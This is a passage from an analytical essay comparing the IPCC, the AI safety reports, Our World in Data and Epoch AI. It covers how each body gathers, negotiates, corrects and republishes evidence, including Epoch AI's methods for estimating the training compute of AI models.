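Climate modellers publish their results, and the IPCC does much of the work of persuading governments to believe them. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Their authors read the published research, including papers based on CMIP's shared experiments, and judge how well it supports each conclusion. Governments then agree on the wording of a short summary.

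Under this arrangement, modellers do not have to win governments' trust alone. A government that distrusts American or British models can nominate its own scientists to help write and review the assessment, and can question the authors before it accepts their summary. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists have no such body between them and their readers, so trust in their figures depends much more on their own reputations.

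### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments are involved from the start, deciding whether to commission a report and then approving its outline. Even at this stage, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel", according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on watching the IPCC's meetings.

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and accredited observer organizations can then nominate authors. A bureau of experts elected by the governments chooses among the nominees and may add others. Each team should include a range of scientific views and normally at least two people from developing countries, which responds to the complaints about the early IPCC. According to Carbon Brief, the sixth assessment had more than 700 authors, all volunteers.

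The drafts go through three rounds of comments:

1. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts review the second draft, for at least eight weeks.
3. Governments comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers.

Two to four review editors for each chapter check that the authors have considered every substantial comment. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a critic can see how the authors dealt with an objection.

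Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line. They only "accept" the chapters behind it, which means they find the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each sentence. The cover of the full report must include the words "but not approved in detail". Approval also means that the summary is consistent with the chapters. But the authors may afterwards edit the chapters to match the summary, so wording that governments negotiated can enter the scientific text. The authors make these changes themselves and must list them in writing, which limits this risk.

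### Confidence and likelihood

A government reading thousands of pages needs to know which findings are solid. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors two scales for showing this.

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement supports high confidence. If the evidence is limited and scientists disagree, the authors report that and assign no level of confidence. Confidence is a judgment about how well a finding is supported, so "high confidence" does not correspond to any percentage.

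The likelihood scale does use percentages, which authors can take from statistics, models or expert judgment:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100 per cent |
| Very likely | 90–100 per cent |
| Likely | 66–100 per cent |
| About as likely as not | 33–66 per cent |
| Unlikely | 0–33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 per cent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 per cent |

In *Climate Change 2021*, the summary of the latest physical science report, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) applied this scale to their estimate of how much humans had warmed the earth's surface between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. Their best estimate was 1.07°C, with a "likely" range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C, meaning that they saw at least a 66 per cent chance that the true value lay within it. Thermometers had recorded about 1.06°C of warming over the same period, so the best estimate attributes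 all of it to people.

The summary also breaks the total down by cause. Greenhouse gases likely caused 1.0°C to 2.0°C of warming. Other human influences, mainly pollution particles that reflect sunlight, likely offset up to 0.8°C of this. The sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. The ranges for gases and particles are wide because scientists find it hard to separate the two effects, but their combined effect has to roughly match the measured warming.

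Other findings in the same summary are much weaker. It reports only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans have contributed to the loss of ice in Antarctica. A policymaker can therefore see which findings are less certain, which is harder with the Federation's warhead counts because they have no margins of error. Readers still need to know the scale's definitions, and Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence that people interpret the same word differently when the outcome would be more serious.

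### Negotiating the summary

In 2021 about 300 delegates spent 11 days online approving the summary of the physical science report. The draft stated that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg wanted the sentence to call human influence the unequivocal cause, according to *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. France, Britain, Jamaica and others agreed, but Saudi Arabia, China and India objected. The authors proposed a version that included "unequivocal". Delegates then replaced "climate system" with the parts of it where the human role was beyond doubt, and Saudi Arabia accepted the compromise after another small change. The published sentence reads, "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

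Here the governments made the sentence stronger and more exact than the scientists' draft, although people often assume that governments water down the science. Saudi Arabia had also agreed to the sentence, which makes it awkward for Saudi negotiators to dispute the point at later climate talks. De Pryck calls this government "ownership" of the findings and considers it one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing with policymakers.

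Approval works less well when a finding affects a treaty that governments are still negotiating. In 2014, during the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Authors complained that policymakers were now writing their own summary. The philosopher John Broome, an author that year, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign.

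Governments cannot easily insert a claim that the authors reject, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But they can agree to delete claims, so the summary is more likely to omit something important than to state something false. The omitted material remains in the chapters, which few ministers read.

The IPCC describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. For example, the 2021 summary concludes that limiting warming to any given level requires at least net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, which means removing as much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as people emit. The IPCC thus tells governments what stopping the warming would require without telling them to do it. Epoch AI follows a similar rule when it describes what a compute threshold would imply without recommending one.

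The dispute over the Kyoto Protocol shows a weakness in this formula. Whether a treaty reduced emissions is a factual question, and the answer is highly relevant to anyone designing the next treaty. Governments resisted the answer because it could have weakened their positions in the talks, so in practice they help decide how relevant the IPCC is allowed to be.

Approving a report does not commit a government to its findings either. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the same report at the UN climate conference.

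### The glacier error and the hacked emails

In 2007 the IPCC's report on the effects of climate change said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was very high if warming continued at its current rate. This was physically implausible, since many of the glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. The source was a report by WWF, an environmental group, which had relied on a magazine article about one scientist's remarks. Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but the date stayed in. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010.

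Line-by-line approval did not prevent this, because the claim was in a chapter, which delegates had accepted as a whole, and not in the Summary for Policymakers. Government approval is also a poor way to catch factual errors. It tests whether a sentence is acceptable to every delegation, and few diplomats have the expertise to check a claim about how fast glaciers melt.

The error came to light at a bad time, after hackers had released more than a thousand emails in November 2009 from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, whose temperature record the IPCC used. In one email, the unit's director told a colleague that he would keep two papers he considered poor out of the next IPCC report, but both appeared in it. An independent inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but criticized them for not being open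 enough with their data and with people who requested it.

The large number of authors gives some protection against this kind of interference. Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries for the next physical science report. A single author would have struggled to keep inconvenient work out, though an entire field could still overlook the same things.

The IPCC and the UN's secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process was successful overall but called for better management, stronger review editors and more careful language about uncertainty. It also found that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest for its leaders. In 2011 the IPCC adopted one that requires its authors and officials to declare interests that could affect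 their judgment. That November it also revised its rules on reviews and approval sessions (IPCC 2011).

The new rules on sources no longer allow authors to cite blogs, broadcasts or privately shared scientific results, and they generally exclude newspapers and magazines. Authors can still cite environmental groups' reports after checking their quality. The 2035 claim might therefore have passed under the new rules, since the authors cited WWF and not the magazine. It would have failed only if someone had traced the citation back to its source, as authors are now expected to do.

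The procedure for correcting errors was probably a bigger improvement. A person who suspects an error reports it to the IPCC's secretariat. If the chapter's authors agree, they draft a correction, with outside help if they lack the expertise. If they disagree, a small group examines the text, and the dispute can go to a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If the parties still can't agree on a correction, the IPCC can publish a notice that the point is contested. Many steps have a two-month limit, so a difficult case could take most of a year.

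This procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. When SIPRI learns something new, it revises its figures as far back as 1950, whereas an IPCC finding stands until the next assessment, usually five to seven years later.

### Too cautious or too alarming

Critics have accused the IPCC both of understating the danger and of exaggerating it. In 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues accused it of understatement. As *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* summarizes their argument, scientists find it easiest to agree on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so a consensus report may play down extreme ones.

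In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any rapid future change in how ice sheets flow, which scientists understood too poorly to estimate. The IPCC disclosed the omission in the report, but a coastal planner who saw only the range could have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledges part of the criticism, warning that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier ones. It suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, and encourages them to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects. The 2021 report did this for sea level, stating with low confidence that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

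Those who accuse the IPCC of alarmism can point to the glacier error, which made the danger look far greater than it was. The InterAcademy Council also criticized the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change for expressing high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. In 2014 the economist Richard Tol left the team writing the next such summary because he thought it had become too alarmist. Many studies the IPCC assessed also used RCP8.5, a very high emissions path that researchers often mistook for the expected one.

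The IPCC's defenders reply that a report on risk has to cover bad outcomes, and that the IPCC judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely in its 2021 report. The record on global temperature also does not suggest that projections were consistently exaggerated. Hausfather and colleagues tested old projections, some from IPCC reports, and found that about as many of those that failed were too low as too high.

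The charge of understatement seems more serious than the charge of exaggeration. Most of the exaggerations came from poor sourcing or loose wording, which better rules can reduce. The tendency towards caution comes from the requirement to agree, which the IPCC cannot drop without losing the governments' acceptance.

### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC, along with the UN's climate convention and dozens of other organizations. Under the IPCC's rules, every country in the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization counts as a member, so withdrawal mainly means the government stops attending meetings and contributing money. American officials had already skipped an IPCC meeting in early 2025.

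American scientists can still take part, because observer organizations can nominate them and the bureau can choose authors without a nomination. A group of American universities began nominating scientists in 2025. The IPCC loses money and administrative help, and the world's second-largest emitter will no longer approve its summaries. But that approval seems to have meant little under a hostile administration, which in 2018 disowned a report it had just approved.

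The remaining governments may do more to delay the next assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported in late 2025 that many of them wanted all three main reports in time for the 2028 review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement. Others wanted more time to study the drafts. Each side argued that its timetable would be fairer to developing countries. They agreed only that work could continue in 2026, and delegates were pessimistic about settling the rest. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a minority can hold up the schedule as well as the wording.

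### Two panels for AI

Two bodies now do part of what advocates of an "IPCC for AI" wanted. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It gathers the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them, but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, leads the work.

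Bengio's team for the first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 experts. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of an advisory panel. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) says 33 countries nominated members, probably because it counts the three organizations as countries. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text without needing governments to approve it.

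*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* calls the Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. Its author, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Safety Report, so he is assessing his own work in part. He adds that the report can record where scientists already agree but does not bring them to agreement, and he thinks giving its team that task too would be a mistake.

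The US position changed quickly. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris told the British summit that governments should address the full range of AI's risks. In February 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. When the second edition of the Safety Report appeared in February 2026, the United States did not back it.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and its mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Bommasani had already warned that American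 hostility might jeopardise the panel's role.

China-based institutions have been more welcoming. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several European universities, calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and describes the IPCC as a blueprint. But it credits the IPCC with "policy-relevant recommendations", and the IPCC's rules are designed to avoid making recommendations. Governments that expect them from the UN panel may be disappointed or press it to exceed its mandate.

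The Safety Report avoids the IPCC's slowest step because its wording does not have to be negotiated with governments such as Saudi Arabia or the United States. But this also means that no government has committed itself to the findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself. The UN panel gains some legitimacy from the vote that appointed it, especially among countries with no large AI companies. It will have a harder time influencing the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

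### What an AI panel can assess

The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science considered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January, and governments approved the summary on 6 August. A six-month gap makes little difference to an estimate of warming since the nineteenth century, but it can leave an AI report describing models that developers have already replaced. The Safety Report's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 to reduce this problem.

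Much of the evidence also remains inside companies. The IPCC allows authors to use unpublished material, but they must give its staff a copy, reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it in case someone later alleges an error. An AI company would be unlikely to accept this for its internal safety tests, since the reviewers might include employees of its competitors or officials of a rival state. The Safety Report does not require peer review and lets its writers judge each source by its originality, influence and openness about methods. It can therefore use recent work and company documents, but nobody can apply the openness criterion to results that a company withholds.

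*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends "tiered disclosure", which would presumably give some people more detail than the public sees. For example, a few panel members might read a company's full test results and publish a judgment on them. That would be better than having no independent reader, but everyone else would have to take the judgment on trust, as they did with the Federation's private conversations with officials.

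A panel also needs results that it can compare. In CMIP, dozens of climate models run the same experiments. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI testing as an immature science in which rewording a question can greatly change a model's score, so two companies' results may differ because of their methods rather than their models. Ho and colleagues suggested that an AI commission could begin by writing a common conceptual framework, as the UN-backed panel on biodiversity did, and by publishing research agendas. This would take longer to impress people than a list of findings, but it would give later reports firmer results to assess.

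For now, yearly reports are best suited to questions whose answers change slowly, and are much less useful for deciding whether a model due out next month is dangerous. They can explain how a type of harm might occur, compare the evidence for different safeguards, and identify where scientists disagree. For example, the first Safety Report found broad agreement that people should judge the danger of openly released models by their "marginal" risk, meaning how much they add to what someone could already do with other tools. Legislators could see from this which question to ask, even though experts still disagreed about how large the added risk was.

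The IPCC's language for uncertainty would suit AI better than its approval process. On many questions about advanced AI, an honest panel would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and assign no level of confidence. Bommasani observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Reports written by consensus also tend to leave such outcomes out. If governments had to agree on every sentence about human extinction, they would probably produce a vague one or none. The Safety Report can describe the experts' disagreement because it does not need governments to sign off on it.

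## Our World in Data: selecting and republishing others' figures

Like the IPCC, Our World in Data works mainly with figures that other people have produced, but it doesn't need any government's approval. Global Change Data Lab, the charity that runs the site, had only 14 employees in 2025 and works with researchers at the University of Oxford. That year its charts had more than 600 million views on Wikipedia alone, according to Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Publications that cited the site include the American president's 2025 economic report, the World Bank's World Development Report, a US Department of Energy report on greenhouse gases and a United Nations report on climate lawsuits.

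Readers could get nearly all of these figures from the organizations that produced them, but it would take a lot of work. Our World in Data chooses one series where several exist and makes series from different sources compatible. One source may use "Ivory Coast" and another "Côte d'Ivoire", which a computer would treat as two countries. The staff standardize such names, decide which countries belong to each region, convert units and calculate amounts per person. They also explain what a figure means and how people misread it. The site gives away its charts and the code behind them, and the data where the original source's licence allows. Each chart names its source and has a label showing whether the site's own processing was "minor" or "major".

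### Origins and money

Max Roser began collecting the data in 2011 for a book about global problems. The next year he moved to Oxford to work with Tony Atkinson, an economist who had studied inequality for decades. Atkinson had found a typo in one of his printed books and was unhappy that he could not fix it, so the two decided to put Roser's project online, where they could correct mistakes. Roser built the first version at night and at weekends, paying for it by working as a bicycle tour guide. He launched the site in May 2014, according to Our World in Data's history of the project (2019).

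The site nearly closed at the end of 2015, when its first grant, £75,883 from the Nuffield Foundation, ran out. A reader organized an appeal, and 139 people gave $26,086. The Gates Foundation made its first grant in August 2016. Two years later the team set up the charity to own and maintain the website, while the researchers stayed at the university.

The charity's income in 2025 came from these sources:

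| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and large gifts for any purpose | £2,214,518 | 49 per cent |
| Gates Foundation | £1,471,108 | 32 per cent |
| Wellcome Trust | £467,502 | 10 per cent |
| 886 individual readers | £277,729 | 6 per cent |
| Investments | £120,619 | 3 per cent |
| **Total** | **£4,551,476** | |

The accounts do not name the donors behind the largest share, although the website lists its supporters. SIPRI's lists are more useful to a suspicious reader because they give amounts. But Our World in Data depends far less than SIPRI on governments, which are the source or the subject of many of its figures. It is also in better financial health. At the end of 2025 it held £6.6 million, about two years' spending.

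The two named foundations fund particular subjects. Gates's grant emphasizes public health and development, and Wellcome's covers mental health, infectious diseases and the effects of climate change. Donors therefore have some influence over which topics the site covers in depth, though this is different from influence over the numbers.

The site does not try to be neutral in the other two senses. Part of its mission, according to its *About* page, is to "drive informed action" on the world's largest problems. Roser has written that he was angry to discover, after years of education, how much progress he had never heard about. He wanted other people to see that progress, and his motive is relevant to the poverty chart below.

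### Case counts, tests and vaccinations

At the start of 2020 the Our World in Data team had eight people, who updated most charts by hand about once a year. In late February they turned almost entirely to COVID-19. *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* (Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao, 2024) describes team members spending early mornings copying case numbers out of the World Health Organization's reports. The reports contained obvious mistakes, such as global totals that did not match the sum of the country figures and running totals of deaths that were lower than the previous day's.

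Then the WHO moved its daily deadline for counting cases from 9 a.m. to midnight, starting with its report of 18 March. The Our World in Data team explained the change in a statement that FEE, an American free-market foundation, quoted at the time. If the new deadline was the midnight before the old one, that report added only 15 hours of cases. The total for a country finding ten cases an hour would have risen by 150 instead of the usual 240, wrongly suggesting a slowdown. Our World in Data switched to figures from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

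It changed its source for cases and deaths twice more. Unlike the first switch, which was a judgement about quality, these two depended on who was still publishing, and how often. In November Our World in Data (2020) moved to Johns Hopkins University to keep updating every day. When Johns Hopkins announced that it would stop publishing in March 2023, Our World in Data (2023) went back to the WHO and replaced the entire series with the WHO's numbers. The charts kept the same web addresses, so someone checking an old quotation could find a different number.

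The number of confirmed COVID-19 cases means little without the number of tests, and nobody had a global dataset of tests. Joe Hasell, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and their colleagues began building one in March 2020. Some countries counted people tested and others counted swabs. If a country tests 1,000 people, 200 of them twice, it can report 1,000 tests or 1,200. If 60 of those people are infected, the share testing positive is 6 per cent by the first count and 5 per cent by the second. The team spent months asking national health bodies what their numbers meant and marked the unit for each country on the chart. The dataset eventually covered more than 130 countries and territories.

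Late in 2020 the team asked international health institutions whether any of them planned to collect vaccination figures. None did, so Edouard Mathieu persuaded his colleagues to do it. They automated what they could, but some governments announced their figures only in press releases or on video, so someone had to watch the press conferences each day and write the numbers down. The dataset grew to cover 210 countries and territories. The WHO and many newspapers adopted it, and President Biden tweeted an animated chart made from the site's data. President Trump had earlier held up one of the site's charts in the Oval Office.

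The team put its data and code publicly on GitHub. More than 700 people contributed by finding official sources, translating them or reporting suspicious numbers. Officials from some countries also contacted the team to clarify figures. Hasell and colleagues described the testing data in *Scientific Data* in 2020, and Mathieu and colleagues the vaccination data in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. Peer reviewers can assess a method but can hardly check daily numbers from 210 places, so the volunteers and officials, many of whom could read the original announcements, were probably the better safeguard.

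For vaccinations, the site had gone from republishing others' figures to being the only global source. Comparing its numbers with the WHO's could not verify them, because the WHO was using the same dataset. Mathieu and colleagues also credit unconditional donations, which let the team start months before anyone offered money for pandemic work.

### The poverty chart

In January 2019, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bill Gates tweeted a chart by Roser that showed the share of people in extreme poverty falling from 94 per cent in 1820 to 10 per cent. Reason's *Global Poverty Decline Denialism* repeats these figures in an attack on the chart's critics. The best known critic, the anthropologist Jason Hickel, wrote in the *Guardian* that the chart was misleading. Hickel (2019) then made his case at greater length in *A Letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*. Pinker,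 a psychologist, had used the chart to argue that the world was getting better.

Hickel thought the chart's poverty line, $1.90 a day at 2011 US prices, was far too low. About 700 million people lived below it, but the UN's food agency counted 815 million who did not get enough calories for even minimal activity. Hickel preferred $7.40 a day, which one researcher had estimated people need for a normal life expectancy. With that line, the share of people in poverty fell only from 71 per cent in 1981 to 58 per cent in 2013, and the number of poor people rose from 3.2 billion to 4.2 billion.

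Roser and Hasell, in *The Fight against Global Poverty*, agree that $1.90 is "a very low threshold". The share of people in poverty fell on both lines, so Hickel's figures are consistent with the claim that poverty became less common after 1981. But they show that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the line, and that readers cannot learn from a chart of shares whether the number of poor people rose or fell.

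His objection to the early data was more damaging. The World Bank's household surveys begin in 1981. For 1820 to 1970 the chart used work by the economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who combined estimates of each country's output, population and income distribution. Suppose output per person was $3 a day. If a tenth of the people received 7 per cent of the income, they had $2.10 each and were above the poverty line. If they received 6 per cent, they had $1.80 and were below it. An error of one percentage point in estimating a nineteenth-century income share could therefore move a tenth of a country into or out of poverty.

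Hickel also argued that the two kinds of data measure different things. The surveys try to count food that families grow themselves and gifts from relatives. He said the older estimates took little account of these, or of what people got from forests and rivers. If so, some of the apparent fall in poverty could reflect people moving from uncounted to counted work.

Hasell and Roser replied on 5 February in Our World in Data's *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* (2019), which explains how researchers reconstruct past incomes. Another post on the site, *Does the impressive historical decline in poverty capture non-market transactions?*, answers the point about uncounted work in detail. Historians estimate the value of farm output by multiplying the area under each crop by its yield and price, so the estimate includes grain that a family ate as well as grain it sold. According to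 the post, the margin of error is considerable, but the method did not create the decline.

Two days later Hickel responded in *A Response to Max Roser* (2019), republished on the website Resilience. He conceded that he had simplified when he called one measure income and the other consumption, and accepted that the old data include some goods that nobody sold. But he said the data omit whatever people took from common land. If a colonial government encloses a forest and sells the timber, measured output rises, although the villagers have lost their game and fodder. He also checked the underlying data and found figures from before 1900 for only three countries in Asia, three in Latin America and none in Africa.

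Branko Milanovic, a leading expert on global inequality, defended parts of both positions in *Global poverty over the long-term* (2019). He called Roser's work "absolutely crucial and indispensable" and blamed Pinker and Gates for ignoring its caveats, but he agreed with Hickel that the old data probably overstate the decline in poverty. Bourguignon and Morrisson had so little information on how income was distributed that they divided the world into 33 groups and assigned the same distribution to 37 African countries in one of them. Milanovic thought this made the poverty figures particularly fragile.

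Hickel wanted the chart taken down or, failing that, to carry a warning whenever it was shown that the two methods are not comparable, that the early data for poor countries are extremely sparse, and that the figures leave out the damage colonization did to people's livelihoods. In *A response to that Vox article about the global poverty debate*, he added that a similar chart in an economics textbook is less of a problem because academics know how weak the early estimates are. Most people who saw Gates's tweet would not have known this.

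The site later changed its source. Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) uses estimates by the economic historian Michail Moatsos, "with major processing". Above the data, the site now says that the figures before 1981 come from historical reconstructions and the later ones from surveys, which partly meets Hickel's first demand. In a post on the chart-sharing site Voronoi, the team puts the share below $1.90 in 1820 at 8 in 10, compared with 94 per cent in the chart that Gates tweeted. Moatsos also calculated poverty from the cost of basic needs, with a separate line for each country and year, and got 76 per cent.

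In all three estimates, most people were extremely poor in 1820 and about a tenth were two centuries later. But Our World in Data could have published any of them, and each would have given a different impression of how much poverty had fallen. The staff had to use their judgement to choose among them, and to choose between poverty lines of $1.90 and $7.40. The site also averages Moatsos's early figures over each decade to allow for their uncertainty, but the smoother line may make the figures look more certain to readers. A shaded range would better show how uncertain estimates of incomes in 1820 are.

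The Gates Foundation was already funding the site when Gates tweeted its chart. This is not evidence that the money affected the data, which came from academic economists and the World Bank, but it gave critics an easy reason for suspicion. The argument about the history has continued with other kinds of evidence. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2022) uses wages, height and death rates since the sixteenth century instead of national output.

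### From SIPRI's spreadsheet to a chart

Most of the site's charts involve less judgement. SIPRI released its latest military spending figures on 27 April 2026, and Our World in Data downloaded the spreadsheet that day. The series was in the site's database by the next afternoon, according to the site's record for *Military expenditure (constant US$)* (2026). The site labels its processing "minor". The staff did not change SIPRI's regional totals but gave them names such as "Africa (SIPRI)", presumably because other sources divide the world differently.

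The record also reproduces SIPRI's warnings at length, including its advice about comparing countries and an old note comparing some totals with the "previous" release of April 2016. SIPRI tells readers always to consult the footnotes for each country, but the record omits them. It also has no field for the blue and red print that SIPRI uses to mark estimates and uncertain figures. Readers of the chart may therefore mistake the number for China, which is partly guesswork about research spending, for an official figure.

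The site could fix this by carrying over the colours, which would be worth doing because many more people will see the chart than will open SIPRI's spreadsheet. The chart does name SIPRI, so a careful reader can check the spreadsheet.

### The loss of household surveys

Our World in Data also depends on sources its readers may never have heard of. In many poor countries officials do not register most deaths, so researchers learn about them by asking families. The Demographic and Health Surveys began doing this in 1984 and now include more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, usually with 5,000 to 30,000 households each. A UN group uses the answers to estimate how many mothers or children die, and Our World in Data turns these estimates into charts.

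The United States paid for most of this through its aid agency, USAID. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract, which was worth $236.8 million over five years (Jerving, 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). Surveys were under way or in preparation in 23 countries. In ten of these, including Nigeria and Indonesia, interviewers had collected the answers but nobody had finished the analysis. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* (2025) adds that the surveys were the UN's only source on maternal deaths in 24 countries. In that article, the site asks governments and foundations to restore the funding, so it does make recommendations when its own sources are in danger.

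PRB, an American population research group, reported on the damage a year later in *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The surveys had supplied 16 per cent of the data on deaths of children under five in the UN's 2024 population estimates. For the least developed countries the share was 57 per cent, and in some countries the surveys provided 80 to 90 per cent of all the data.

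The Gates Foundation gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million, which saved the surveys in progress. Fifteen were under way in May 2026. But the programme is smaller, some countries have postponed their surveys, and its staff have stopped revising the core questionnaire. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had little success finding other donors.

Readers of the charts might not notice any of this for years, because UN statisticians can use models to fill gaps between surveys. A line for child deaths may continue smoothly after the last interview, with less and less evidence behind it. Our World in Data could not replace the lost information, since the surveys cost about $47 million a year and the charity spent £3.2 million on everything it did in 2025. Republishing costs little because others have already paid to collect the data. Because of the rescue, one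 foundation is now the largest donor to the surveys and the largest named donor to the site that publishes charts based on them.

### Charts about AI

Our World in Data republishes other organisations' figures on AI, as it does on its other subjects. Its chart of the computation used to train notable AI systems uses data from Epoch AI. Its charts of private investment in AI use figures from Stanford's AI Index, which gets them from the data firm Quid.

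Republication makes Epoch AI's figures easier to find and understand, and brings them to people who would never visit its website. Our World in Data's public code lets anyone check whether it changed a number. Its staff may also catch some mistakes, as they did with the WHO's reports in 2020, but they could see those mistakes because the numbers contradicted each other. If Epoch AI thinks a company used 30,000 chips when it used 10,000, its estimate of the training compute could be three times too high without contradicting anything else in the database, and Our World in Data would republish the error.

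The team could drop the WHO as a source in 2020 because other organizations were counting the same cases, but it has no alternative when only one organization has estimated the computing power used in a secret training run. It can explain the method and show the margin of error, but it can't tell whether the number is right without information from the developer or a second, independent estimate.

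Readers can tell that two websites are using the same estimate when each chart names its source. They may now be more likely to miss that name. Global Change Data Lab reports that AI tools increasingly use Our World in Data's work, and raises concerns about accuracy and attribution. If a chatbot gives a figure for training compute without mentioning Epoch AI, the user can't tell where it came from.

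## Epoch AI: estimating AI trends from outside the companies

Epoch AI collects published evidence to estimate quantities that AI companies often keep secret. SIPRI does roughly the same for military budgets, and the Federation of American Scientists does so for warheads. Epoch AI's founders started in 2021 with details of a few hundred AI models. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, its public database covered more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950.

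### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it has two main methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. It prefers to count the operations. A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

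training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta, for example, published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported the same total. The match is weak evidence for the formula, since Meta probably used it too, but it shows that an outsider with the two numbers can reproduce the developer's figure. That figure is almost four times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

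Outsiders also need to know how a model is built. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the formula should count only those. A company might announce a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. If every parameter is active, the training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the EU threshold. If only 50 billion are active, it is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

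The other method multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the training time. When a developer does not publish the working speed, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' peak speed by their utilization, the share of that peak they achieve, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of computing, summed across all the V100 chips used. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and a utilization of 30 per cent, which gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A utilization of 50 per cent would give 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Because this method relies on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

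### When the developer discloses neither

For some models, Epoch AI has neither the parameter and token counts nor the hardware and training time. Its estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. When even those reports are missing, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. It repeats this for many benchmarks and checks whether the estimate stays similar when some are left out.

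The method overestimates compute when a company has found a more efficient way to train, because the company's model will score higher for the same compute. Restricting the comparison to models of similar efficiency helps, but an outsider may not know about a secret improvement. The estimates are also useless for studying how compute affects scores, because Epoch AI assumes that relationship in order to make them. Epoch AI marks them so that other researchers can leave them out.

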